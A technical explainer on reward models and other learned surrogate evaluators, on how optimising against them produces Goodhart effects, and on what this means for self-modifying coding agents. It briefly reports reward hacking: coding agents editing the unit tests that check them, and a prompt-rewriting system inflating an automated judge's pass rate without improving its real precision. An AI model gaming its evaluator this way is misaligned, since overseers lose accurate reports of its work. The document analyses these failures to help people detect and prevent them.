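# Learned surrogate evaluators and reward-model over-optimisation in self-modifying systems

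## Slow trusted evaluators and the fast models trained to imitate them

A learned surrogate evaluator, or *surrogate*, is a fast model trained to predict the verdicts of a slower judge and used in its place. The slower judge is called the *trusted evaluator* because its verdicts count as the standard. It might be an expert reviewer, a panel, an overnight test run, or one person with enough time to think. The most common surrogate is the reward model, a neural network whose numerical output developers use as a training signal for chat assistants and other AI agents.

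Surrogates make it practical to evaluate outputs constantly, but a system that searches hard enough for high scores can find outputs that the surrogate rates well and the trusted evaluator would not. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further gains in the surrogate's score lower the trusted evaluator's score. The problem matters more in a *self-modifying system*, one whose accepted outputs include changes to its own code, prompts, tools or weights, because a wrongly accepted change alters the system that generates the next proposal.

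### An hour, a second and a thousand changes a day

Suppose a software company runs an AI agent that proposes a thousand code changes a day. A senior engineer needs an hour to read one change, run it and think about what it might break. An engineer who spends an eight-hour day on this can judge eight changes, or 0.8% of the total, so judging them all would take 125 engineers. A surrogate needs a second per change and can judge them all in under seventeen minutes. Some of the changes are to the agent itself, such as its instructions, its tools, or the script that picks its next task.

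These numbers are invented, but companies are already in a milder version of this situation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked for a doubling of merged pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) per engineer. By the tenth month, when the company reached that target, each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests, automated review had come to cover more requests than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up, though both measures count only the faults that somebody noticed.

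Automation does not clearly relieve the reviewers, either. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that adopting AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The paper also describes one firm, StrongDM, that forbids human review of code in its instructions to agents. The surrogate in the running case learns from one company's own experts, unlike an off-the-shelf review bot, but the reason for using either is the same.

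### How to make a surrogate

The first step is to collect verdicts. The engineer could score each change out of ten, answer yes or no, or pick the better of two changes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons, which people found easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. They could also declare a tie. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. An average answer took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons collected for a robotics task took less than an hour of human time.

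In the code-review case, the same 700 comparisons would require reviewing 1,400 changes at an hour each, which would take one engineer 175 working days. A slower judge makes a surrogate more useful but provides fewer verdicts to train it on.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to get round this by collecting a few slow judgements and many quick ones, and using the quick ones to help predict the slow ones. In the running case, evaluators would spend a full hour on each of a few dozen changes and give a one-minute first impression of several thousand. To test the idea, the team asked people to compare rough numerical estimates, answering after 15 seconds, again after a further minute, and a last time after three minutes more. In a second task, with longer limits, people judged whether political statements were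 true. The team gathered about 25,000 judgements. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the team had expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. They concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, so whether the idea works remains an open question. One risk is that a surrogate trained mostly on first impressions may learn to reproduce them instead of predicting the slow judgements.

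Next comes the fitting. The surrogate takes in a change $x$ and puts out a number $r(x)$, the *proxy score*. The *trusted score* is the one the engineer gives that change, or would give if asked. Since the verdicts are comparisons, training needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which change the engineer will prefer. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

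$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Here $a \succ b$ means the engineer prefers $a$ to $b$. Equal scores predict that the engineer is equally likely to prefer either. A 1-point lead for $a$ predicts that the engineer prefers it 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead predicts 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

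Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the pairs in the data:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(a,b)} \left[ \mu_a \ln P(a \succ b) + \mu_b \ln P(b \succ a) \right]$$

If the engineer preferred $a$, then $\mu_a = 1$ and $\mu_b = 0$; for a tie, both are one half. If $a$ scores 1 point higher than $b$, the pair adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss when the engineer preferred $a$ and 1.31 when the engineer preferred $b$. In the second case, training will push the two scores towards each other and perhaps past each other.

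Human judges make mistakes, and under the plain formula a mistake adds a large loss when the scores are far apart. Christiano's team therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%, however wide the gap in scores. A careless answer that goes against a lead of 6 points then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 6, so one bad label distorts the fit less.

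The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2.4 does not by itself mean "good enough to merge". The method also makes the common assumption, described in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), that the judge's preferences arise from a hidden "ground-truth" reward function, through some model of how preferences depend on it. The judge can be a person or another system, so the verdicts of a long test run can be treated the same way. This assumption is a strong one for code review. An engineer who prefers $a$ to $b$ for speed, $b$ to $c$ for clarity and $c$ to $a$ for safety has no single ranking, and the best the formula can do with those three verdicts is to give all three changes the same score.

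The surrogate also needs to be tested on verdicts that were not used to train it. Christiano et al. trained several predictors and averaged them, holding out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons (about 37%) for each one. They tuned the training to keep the loss on held-out pairs between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training pairs; a much larger ratio usually means the network has memorised its examples. A company that expects to replace its surrogate from time to time would also want an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of cases with trusted verdicts that it uses to test each new version and never for training. If the surrogate agrees with the engineer on 90 of 100 held-out pairs, that is a good result, but it only measures agreement on pairs from the same source as the training data.

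In the last step, the surrogate scores the agent's behaviour during training. In the 2017 experiments, three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned from the proxy score, people compared new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far. A team can also fit the surrogate once and freeze it, which takes fewer resources. Either way, the surrogate scores everything the agent does, while the human answers only a small sample of questions. Christiano's agents learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, close to the 0.8% that one engineer could cover in the running case.

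### What the score is for

The surrogate's scores can be used in several ways, which put different amounts of optimisation pressure on it. The lightest is *best-of-n*, in which the agent drafts $n$ candidate changes for each task, the surrogate scores them all, and the company keeps the one with the highest score. This affects which changes are selected but leaves the agent's weights as they were. With $n = 16$, the surrogate makes 16,000 judgements a day, which takes about four and a half hours of computation. Making the same number by hand would take 2,000 engineers.

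Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the agent. It treats the proxy score as a reward and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring changes become more likely in future. It helps here to think of the agent as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the changes it might propose. The standard recipe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, maximises the average score minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that training started from:

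$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[ r(x) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The last term is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a policy with a countable set of outputs the definition is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

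and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Say that every change is either short or long, that the agent starts out writing each kind half the time, and that the surrogate happens to favour long ones. After some training the agent writes long changes 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which comes to 0.37 nats. If the agent went all the way and wrote only long changes, it would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

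If long changes are rare at the start, one in a hundred, then moving to only long changes gives a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the starting policy never wrote them, the divergence is infinite. The divergence is therefore largest when something rare becomes common, whether it is a brilliant fix or a trick. It measures the size of the shift but not whether the shift was good.

Best-of-n sampling also shifts the policy, even though it changes no weights. In the fifty-fifty case, an agent that drafts two changes and keeps the higher-scoring one ends up with a long change three times out of four, because it keeps a short one only when both drafts are short. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the original.

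The remaining job is to accept or reject a change that the agent proposes to itself. This yes-or-no decision needs a threshold, which the scores don't provide because their zero point is arbitrary. The company can score the current version as well and require the new one to beat it by some margin, or it can collect enough yes-or-no verdicts from the engineer to learn which score corresponds to "accept". The larger difference is that a bad change to the agent's own instructions affects its next thousand proposals, including further changes to those instructions, whereas a bad ordinary change leaves a fault in the product without changing the agent.

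These uses overlap. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that the same signal can be used to rank candidates immediately or to retrain the policy later, and that several systems do both. They also define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, since a system can only be better according to some standard. In nearly all the work they cover, evaluation relies on an automatic signal of this kind, and people audit the outcomes. Systems that validate and apply their own changes without human review are still the exception in that literature, though Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that they can see only what the leading laboratories publish about their internal work.

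### Where a wrong score comes from

What the company wants from all this is good software, and the engineer's verdict is itself only an estimate of that. Write $V$ for the *true value* of a change, $T$ for its trusted score and $S$ for its proxy score, all on one scale. Then

$$V - S = (V - T) + (T - S)$$

Wang and colleagues treat the whole difference as a single "proxy gap". Separating its parts is useful because different checks detect different parts.

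The term $V - T$ is the trusted evaluator's own error. For example, the engineer spends the full hour reviewing a change and approves it, but misses a flaw that shows up under heavy traffic six months later. A surrogate that imitated the engineer perfectly would approve it too. More verdicts from the same engineer do not reduce this error, and neither does an *audit*, in which the trusted evaluator gives a second verdict on a sample of the surrogate's past cases. To find the error, the company needs evidence from outside the review, such as failures in production or a much longer examination. Evans and colleagues faced the same problem with their political statements, where the "ground truth" was the verdict of professional fact-checkers. They note that this verdict is itself a human judgement, though an especially slow one.

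The term $T - S$ is the surrogate's failure to match the engineer, and it has two different sources. The first is imitation error on familiar cases, such as routine bug fixes, where the surrogate still gets some wrong despite training on many similar examples. There may have been too few verdicts, or the engineer may have been inconsistent. Sometimes the surrogate lacks evidence the engineer used, for example when the engineer ran the program but the surrogate is given only the text of the change. Held-out cases measure imitation error directly, and more verdicts usually reduce it, unless missing evidence is the cause.

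Suppose the agent proposes to replace the company's whole testing framework, and the training data contains nothing similar. The network still outputs a number that looks like any other, but that number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, so it is only a guess at the engineer's verdict. A mismatch between the inputs a surrogate was trained on and those it has to judge is called *distribution shift*. A held-out test does not estimate the error here, because the held-out cases came from the same source as the training cases. An audit can find the error if its sample happens to include the unfamiliar cases.

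Researchers differ on how much this last error matters. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base their programme on the assumption that machine learning can pick up a user's intentions accurately enough. They grant that current methods perform poorly outside the training distribution, but think this bears on the assumption without contradicting it. Evans and colleagues are warier about slow judgements. They warn that a predictor can do reasonably well on most instances and still make large errors on demanding ones, including inputs that people choose in order to fool it. A surrogate that scores 90% on its held-out pairs is consistent with both positions. Which is closer to the truth for a given system depends on how often the system produces unfamiliar cases, and searching for high scores can make it produce them.

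### Where the idea comes from

Engineers faced this problem well before anyone trained a chatbot. *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998) starts from design problems in which time or cost severely limits the number of evaluations. Evolutionary search, in which a program breeds many candidate designs and keeps the fittest, has the same constraint. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin (2005) describes a three-dimensional airflow simulation that takes over ten hours on a high-performance computer to evaluate one shape. Designers therefore fitted fast approximate models to the simulations they could run, and let the search use those models. Jin's survey also covers art and music, where the evaluator is a person who gets tired and the fast model represents that person's opinions, which makes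 it very nearly a reward model. Jin warns that a search relying on the approximation alone is very likely to settle on a "false optimum", a peak of the model that is not a peak of the real function.

Researchers had also been learning rewards from human ratings and rankings well before 2017. Earlier systems handled small problems using hand-picked features. Christiano, Leike and their co-authors scaled the method up to deep networks and far more complex behaviour. The following year, Leike and colleagues turned it into a general research programme. They argued for it partly because agents can need weeks of play to learn one Atari game, and nobody can comment on every move. They also assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

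That assumption fails when a task is too hard for the human even to judge. For such tasks, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a scheme now known as iterated distillation and amplification, which alternates two steps. In *amplification*, a human expert answers a question with help from several copies of the current model, and together they form a slow overseer that is stronger than either alone. In *distillation*, a fast model learns to predict the overseer's answers. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research group that worked with Evans, describes distillation the same way and notes that the early rounds closely resemble predicting ordinary slow judgements.

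In the code-review case, the engineer would break the decision about a large redesign into smaller questions, such as whether any other module depends on the old behaviour and whether the tests cover empty input. Copies of the model would answer these, and the engineer would combine the answers into a verdict. The model would then train on many such verdicts until it could give them directly, in a second. In the next round, the engineer would work with copies of the improved model and could evaluate a redesign that was too difficult before.

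The 2018 experiments show that the loop can run in a very clean setting. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a hand-written program replaced the human in breaking each puzzle down. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem down, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. As noted in the paper, the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

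In those experiments, the fast model copied the overseer's answers. The researchers expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the overseer and train the model to maximise it, which puts a surrogate back under optimisation pressure. Leike and colleagues propose a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained in one round help the user evaluate the agents of the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that keeps imitation but also has the human-and-model team oversee the model as the training target changes.

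In every version, the distilled model becomes part of the next overseer, so its errors can enter the trusted verdict. Suppose the engineer relies on the model's incorrect answer that no other module depends on the old behaviour. The imitation error, which was part of $T - S$ in one round, then becomes part of $V - T$ in the next. Held-out cases from the new round will not expose it, because their verdicts contain the same mistake.

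## Why choosing the highest score picks out the surrogate's errors

A reasonable surrogate is about as likely to overrate a randomly chosen change by the agent as to underrate it. But if the company keeps the change with the highest proxy score out of a thousand, the surrogate has probably overrated that change, because overrating a change raises its score and makes it more likely to be chosen. Selection creates this bias, because the surrogate is the same in both cases. How much damage the bias does depends on the kind of errors the surrogate makes.

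### Normal noise

Keep $T$ for the trusted score and $S$ for the proxy score, and let

$$S = T + Z$$

where the noise $Z$ has mean zero and is independent of $T$. Both follow normal distributions (the bell curve), and scores count from the average change, so $T$ has mean zero as well. The company knows $S$ and wants the expected value of $T$. Define

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

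The covariance of $T$ with $S$ is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, since the noise contributes nothing to it, and the covariance of $kS$ with $S$ is $k\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$, which is also $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. So $T - kS$ has zero covariance with $S$. For jointly normal variables that means independence, so knowing $S$ leaves the average of $T - kS$ at zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = k\,s$$

The remaining $(1-k)s$ is the noise that the company should expect to find in the score.

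When both variances are 1, $k$ is one half and proxy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest proxy score is about 4.6. The change with that score has an expected trusted score of about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error. That change is still better than roughly 99 in 100, but an engineer who judged all 1,000 by hand would on average have found one with a trusted score of 3.24.

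Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and a standard error of 1 on each estimate, the best-looking option will on average look 0.85 better than it is. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, as multiplying by $k$ does here. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as apparently the easiest version of the problem to beat, because Bayes's rule provides the same kind of correction.

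Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the expectation but still ranks the same change first. Shrinkage alters the choice only when the noise differs between changes. Suppose an unusual change scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, and a routine one scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5. The expected trusted scores are 1 and 2, so the company should take the routine change. To make this correction, the company needs to know how noisy the surrogate is on each kind of change, which is much harder than running the surrogate.

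Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the name "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful search for high proxy scores is also, intentionally or not, a search for cases where the proxy overstates the true value. A manager choosing among three options is exposed only to the errors in those three estimates, while an agent that generates its own options can keep searching until it reaches the largest errors within its range.

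Normal noise alone never makes choosing the highest score harmful on average. Since $k$ is positive and constant, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher trusted score. Even with a noise variance of 99, where $k$ is 0.01, the best of 1,000 has a proxy score of about 32 and an expected trusted score of 0.32. Nearly all of that proxy score is noise, but the choice still beats a random pick on average. The model is crude, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that a similar one describes real reward models well. They treat optimisation as picking among independent normal rewards using noisy comparisons, and the growth law they derive from this fitted their experiments with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

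Accept-or-reject decisions need more care, because the average proposal may be worse than what it replaces. Let $T$ now measure the gain over the agent's current version, and suppose the average self-modification has a trusted score of −1, again with unit variances. A proposal that the surrogate scores half a point above the current version then has an expected trusted score of $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 1)$, or −0.25. The company would accept it as an improvement but should expect it to make the agent worse. Under these numbers, the sensible margin for acceptance is a full point, because that is the surrogate score at which the expected gain reaches zero.

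### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail once it becomes a target. The failure caused by noise, described above, is *regressional* Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height does predict ability, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

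*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Suppose the trusted score of a change with $x$ new tests is $x - x^2/40$, because tests help until they begin to slow everything down. Every change in the training data has between 0 and 10 tests, and a surrogate that learns the straight line $0.75x$ is never off by more than 0.63 in that range. If the agent submits a change with 60 tests, the proxy score is 45 and the trusted score is −30. The scores in this example contain no noise, and collecting more verdicts on changes with ten tests or fewer would not have helped much.

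In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may not affect the goal (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that rewrites its own prompts. One rewrite adopted vocabulary that an automated judge scored highly, which raised the judged pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

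*Adversarial* Goodhart covers cases where an agent actively games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could not test this because the models of 2022 were too weak to try it, and the paper warns that its curves may fail once models can. Coding agents have since modified the unit tests meant to check them. But this sort of damage can occur even when the agent does not understand the evaluator's weakness. Wahi points out that just keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate the policy on a flaw.

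A real failure may belong to more than one of these categories. They are useful here because they separate the harmless case, regressional error, from the other three, in which a higher proxy score can predict a lower trusted score. Regressional error can also become serious if the noise is not normally distributed.

### Rare, large errors

Three surrogates score changes whose trusted scores follow a standard normal distribution. The first adds 5 to every trusted score. The second adds normal noise with variance 1. The third matches the trusted score except on one change in 10,000, where a fault unrelated to the change's quality makes it output 100. The lower rows of the table give the expected trusted score of the change that each surrogate scores highest.

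| | Constant offset | Normal noise | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Best of 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Best of 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The offset surrogate has by far the largest errors but still selects perfectly, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Wahi makes the same point about best-of-n in general. The surrogate with the rare fault has the smallest mean absolute error and selects better than the noisy one with up to 1,000 candidates. Larger pools usually contain a faulty score, which ranks highest, so the company's choice is no better than random. A held-out test on 1,000 changes would miss the fault nine times out of ten.

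Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a whole class of errors behaves like this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $z$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{z \to \infty} e^{az} \Pr(Z > z) = \infty \quad \text{for all } a > 0$$

Power laws and lognormal distributions qualify, while the normal distribution does not. Suppose that $T$ and $Z$ are independent, that $T$ has a finite mean, that $Z$ satisfies a slightly stronger version of heavy-tailedness, and that the tail of $T$ is thinner than that of $Z$ by more than a factor of $z$. Then

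$$\lim_{s \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[T \mid S \ge s] = \mathbb{E}[T]$$

When the surrogate's error has a heavy tail, the expected trusted score at the highest proxy scores is no better than that of an unselected change. If the error is instead independent with sufficiently light tails, and trusted scores have no upper limit, the expected trusted score grows without bound as the proxy score rises. The difference arises because the proxy score is the sum of the trusted score and the error. When two normal variables have a very large sum, both are usually large. When one has a heavy tail, a very large sum is probably due to that variable alone, so an extreme proxy score is evidence of an extreme error and provides almost no information about quality.

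*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a version for training with a KL penalty. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target average proxy score and any limit above zero on KL divergence from that policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit. For example, suppose the chance of an error above $z$ is $1/z^3$. A policy that raises the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to its average proxy score, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Another policy that raises the frequency of errors above a million from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 100,000 gains the same 15 with a divergence of only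 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed scores of unit variance, a gain of 15 would require at least 112 nats. If the trusted score has light tails, these low-divergence policies have roughly the same average trusted score as the starting policy.

The theorem matters in practice only if real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but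 would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This is moderately reassuring about those two models. It doesn't establish that other models have light-tailed errors, because the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score is strong evidence of a light-tailed error but not proof. Independent errors with light tails should not cause over-optimisation, yet researchers have repeatedly measured it in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

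### Errors that depend on quality

Suppose 99% of the agent's proposals are ordinary changes whose trusted scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the surrogate scores these exactly. The other 1% replace the testing framework, and each has a trusted score of −3. The training data contained nothing like them, so the surrogate scores them at −3 plus zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. This surrogate is unbiased on both kinds of change, and its errors have light tails.

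Among proposals with a proxy score above 3, about 15% are framework replacements and the average trusted score is 2.4. Above 4, 76% are replacements and the average is −1.3. Above 5, over 99% are replacements and the average is −2.9. An ordinary change must be very good to reach 5, and such changes are rarer than bad ones that the proxy overrates enough to reach it. The average trusted score therefore falls far below that of a random proposal (−0.03), which independent noise could not cause.

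*Catastrophic Goodhart* contains a milder example, where the surrogate is noisy on middling changes and exact on the rest. The paper gives the limit of the expected trusted score as 0, while the formula for normal tails seems to give 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, the score stops growing, so an unbiased surrogate with light tails does not guarantee good results.

Distance from the starting policy does not reliably indicate how much a policy exploits the evaluator's errors. Wahi notes that a small change can concentrate a policy on a nearby exploit, while a large one may move it in a direction where the evaluator stays accurate. In the example, the starting policy already produced the 1% of framework replacements.

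### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually judge a surrogate by its average error on held-out cases, but afterwards they care about *regret*, which is how far the policy produced by optimising the surrogate falls short of the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) works out how the two are related. It measures error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the training distribution, divided by the true reward's range. It scales regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

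They show that in a fixed, finite environment where the data distribution gives every state-action pair some probability, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, the guarantee fails if some bad policy stays within situations that make up a small enough share of the data. A reward model can then meet the error target while overrating those situations enough to make the bad policy optimal under the learned reward. In large environments with many separate ways of doing badly, no data distribution can cover all of them well. Low error can still come with high regret even when training penalises moving away from a reference policy.

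A surrogate with a small average error can still have the maximum regret, although a small enough average error guarantees low regret. For example, a surrogate might choose once among 1,000 possible changes, where trusted scores run from 0 to 1 and the data covers every change equally. If it is right about 999 of them and gives 1.1 to a worthless one, its average error is 0.0011, but it picks the worthless change and its regret is 1, the maximum. Regret cannot exceed the surrogate's error on the best change plus its error on the change it picks. With equal coverage, those two errors add up to at most 1,000 times the average error, so an average error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. With a million possible changes, the same guarantee needs an average error of 0.0000001, which is too small to measure in practice by having engineers review code.

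The negative half proves that a bad surrogate can pass the test, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found something similar in practice. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer using Robometer, a reward model that scores attempts from camera images. Robometer looked accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Those cases were about a sixth of all failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected easy cases in which the robot did very little.

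Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 17.2% by 10.2 percentage points, and raised wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The explanation comes from the KL-charged objective, whose exact optimum is

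$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Training therefore makes an outcome more common if it outscores the outcomes it competes with, even when real successes score higher still. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher than doing nothing. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would lead to more wrong-object stacks in a stacking task. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. The trusted score did not fall in the drawer experiment, so the result was not over-optimisation as defined here. Checking only average accuracy and overall success would not have revealed the problem.

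### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

One response to all this is to look for a proxy whose errors cannot matter. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Writing $J_S$ and $J_T$ for a policy's average proxy and trusted scores, the definition requires that there be no two policies with

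$$J_S(\pi) < J_S(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi')$$

A proxy can rank individual outcomes in the same order as the trusted score but rank agents differently by their average scores. Suppose changes $a$, $b$ and $c$ have trusted scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, so both scores put them in the same order. An agent that always submits $b$ averages 0.6 on the trusted score and 0.4 on the proxy. An agent that flips a fair coin between $a$ and $c$ averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first agent to the second therefore raises the average proxy score and lowers the average trusted score.

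Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. If the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or, in Aouad and colleagues' summary, both rank all policies identically. Non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist if the agent must choose from a finite set of policies or from policies without randomness. The two rewards for the three changes above form such a pair if the agent can't choose among the changes at random.

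This definition is too strict to be very useful for learned surrogates, since it counts practically all of them as hackable because of trade-offs that may never arise. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than the one from Skalse's team. In the running example, the base policy is the agent before training. By this test, the surrogate that was noisy about framework replacements is hackable and the one with normal noise is not.

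Neither definition grades how bad the result is, and regret does this poorly. Say the best possible outcome is worth 100, the worst −100, and doing nothing 10. An agent that achieves 20 has a scaled regret of 0.4, and one that achieves 0 has a regret of 0.5. The numbers are close, but one agent doubled the value of the status quo and the other wiped it out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore use two different reference points. *Baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

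$$\eta \cdot (\text{orthogonal value}) + (1-\eta) \cdot (\text{baseline value})$$

They illustrate it with the building game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. A random arrangement of blocks contains no city, which is a disaster for the player, but a malicious builder could produce something much worse.

### Large outcome spaces and catastrophe

In another paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. The designer fixes the proxy $\hat r$ in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

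Their reference points here are the best expected result from a policy chosen in complete ignorance, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the result of competently maximising an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be close to zero. Let $a$ be a safety threshold between the two, and let $b$ be the average result of maximising the arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. The theorem states that an agent whose expected performance is at or above $a$ must have a proxy that satisfies

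$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(a) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(b)\big)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward $r^*$, which is at most the number of bits the designer must supply. $\mathrm{Bern}(a)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. The number $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome.

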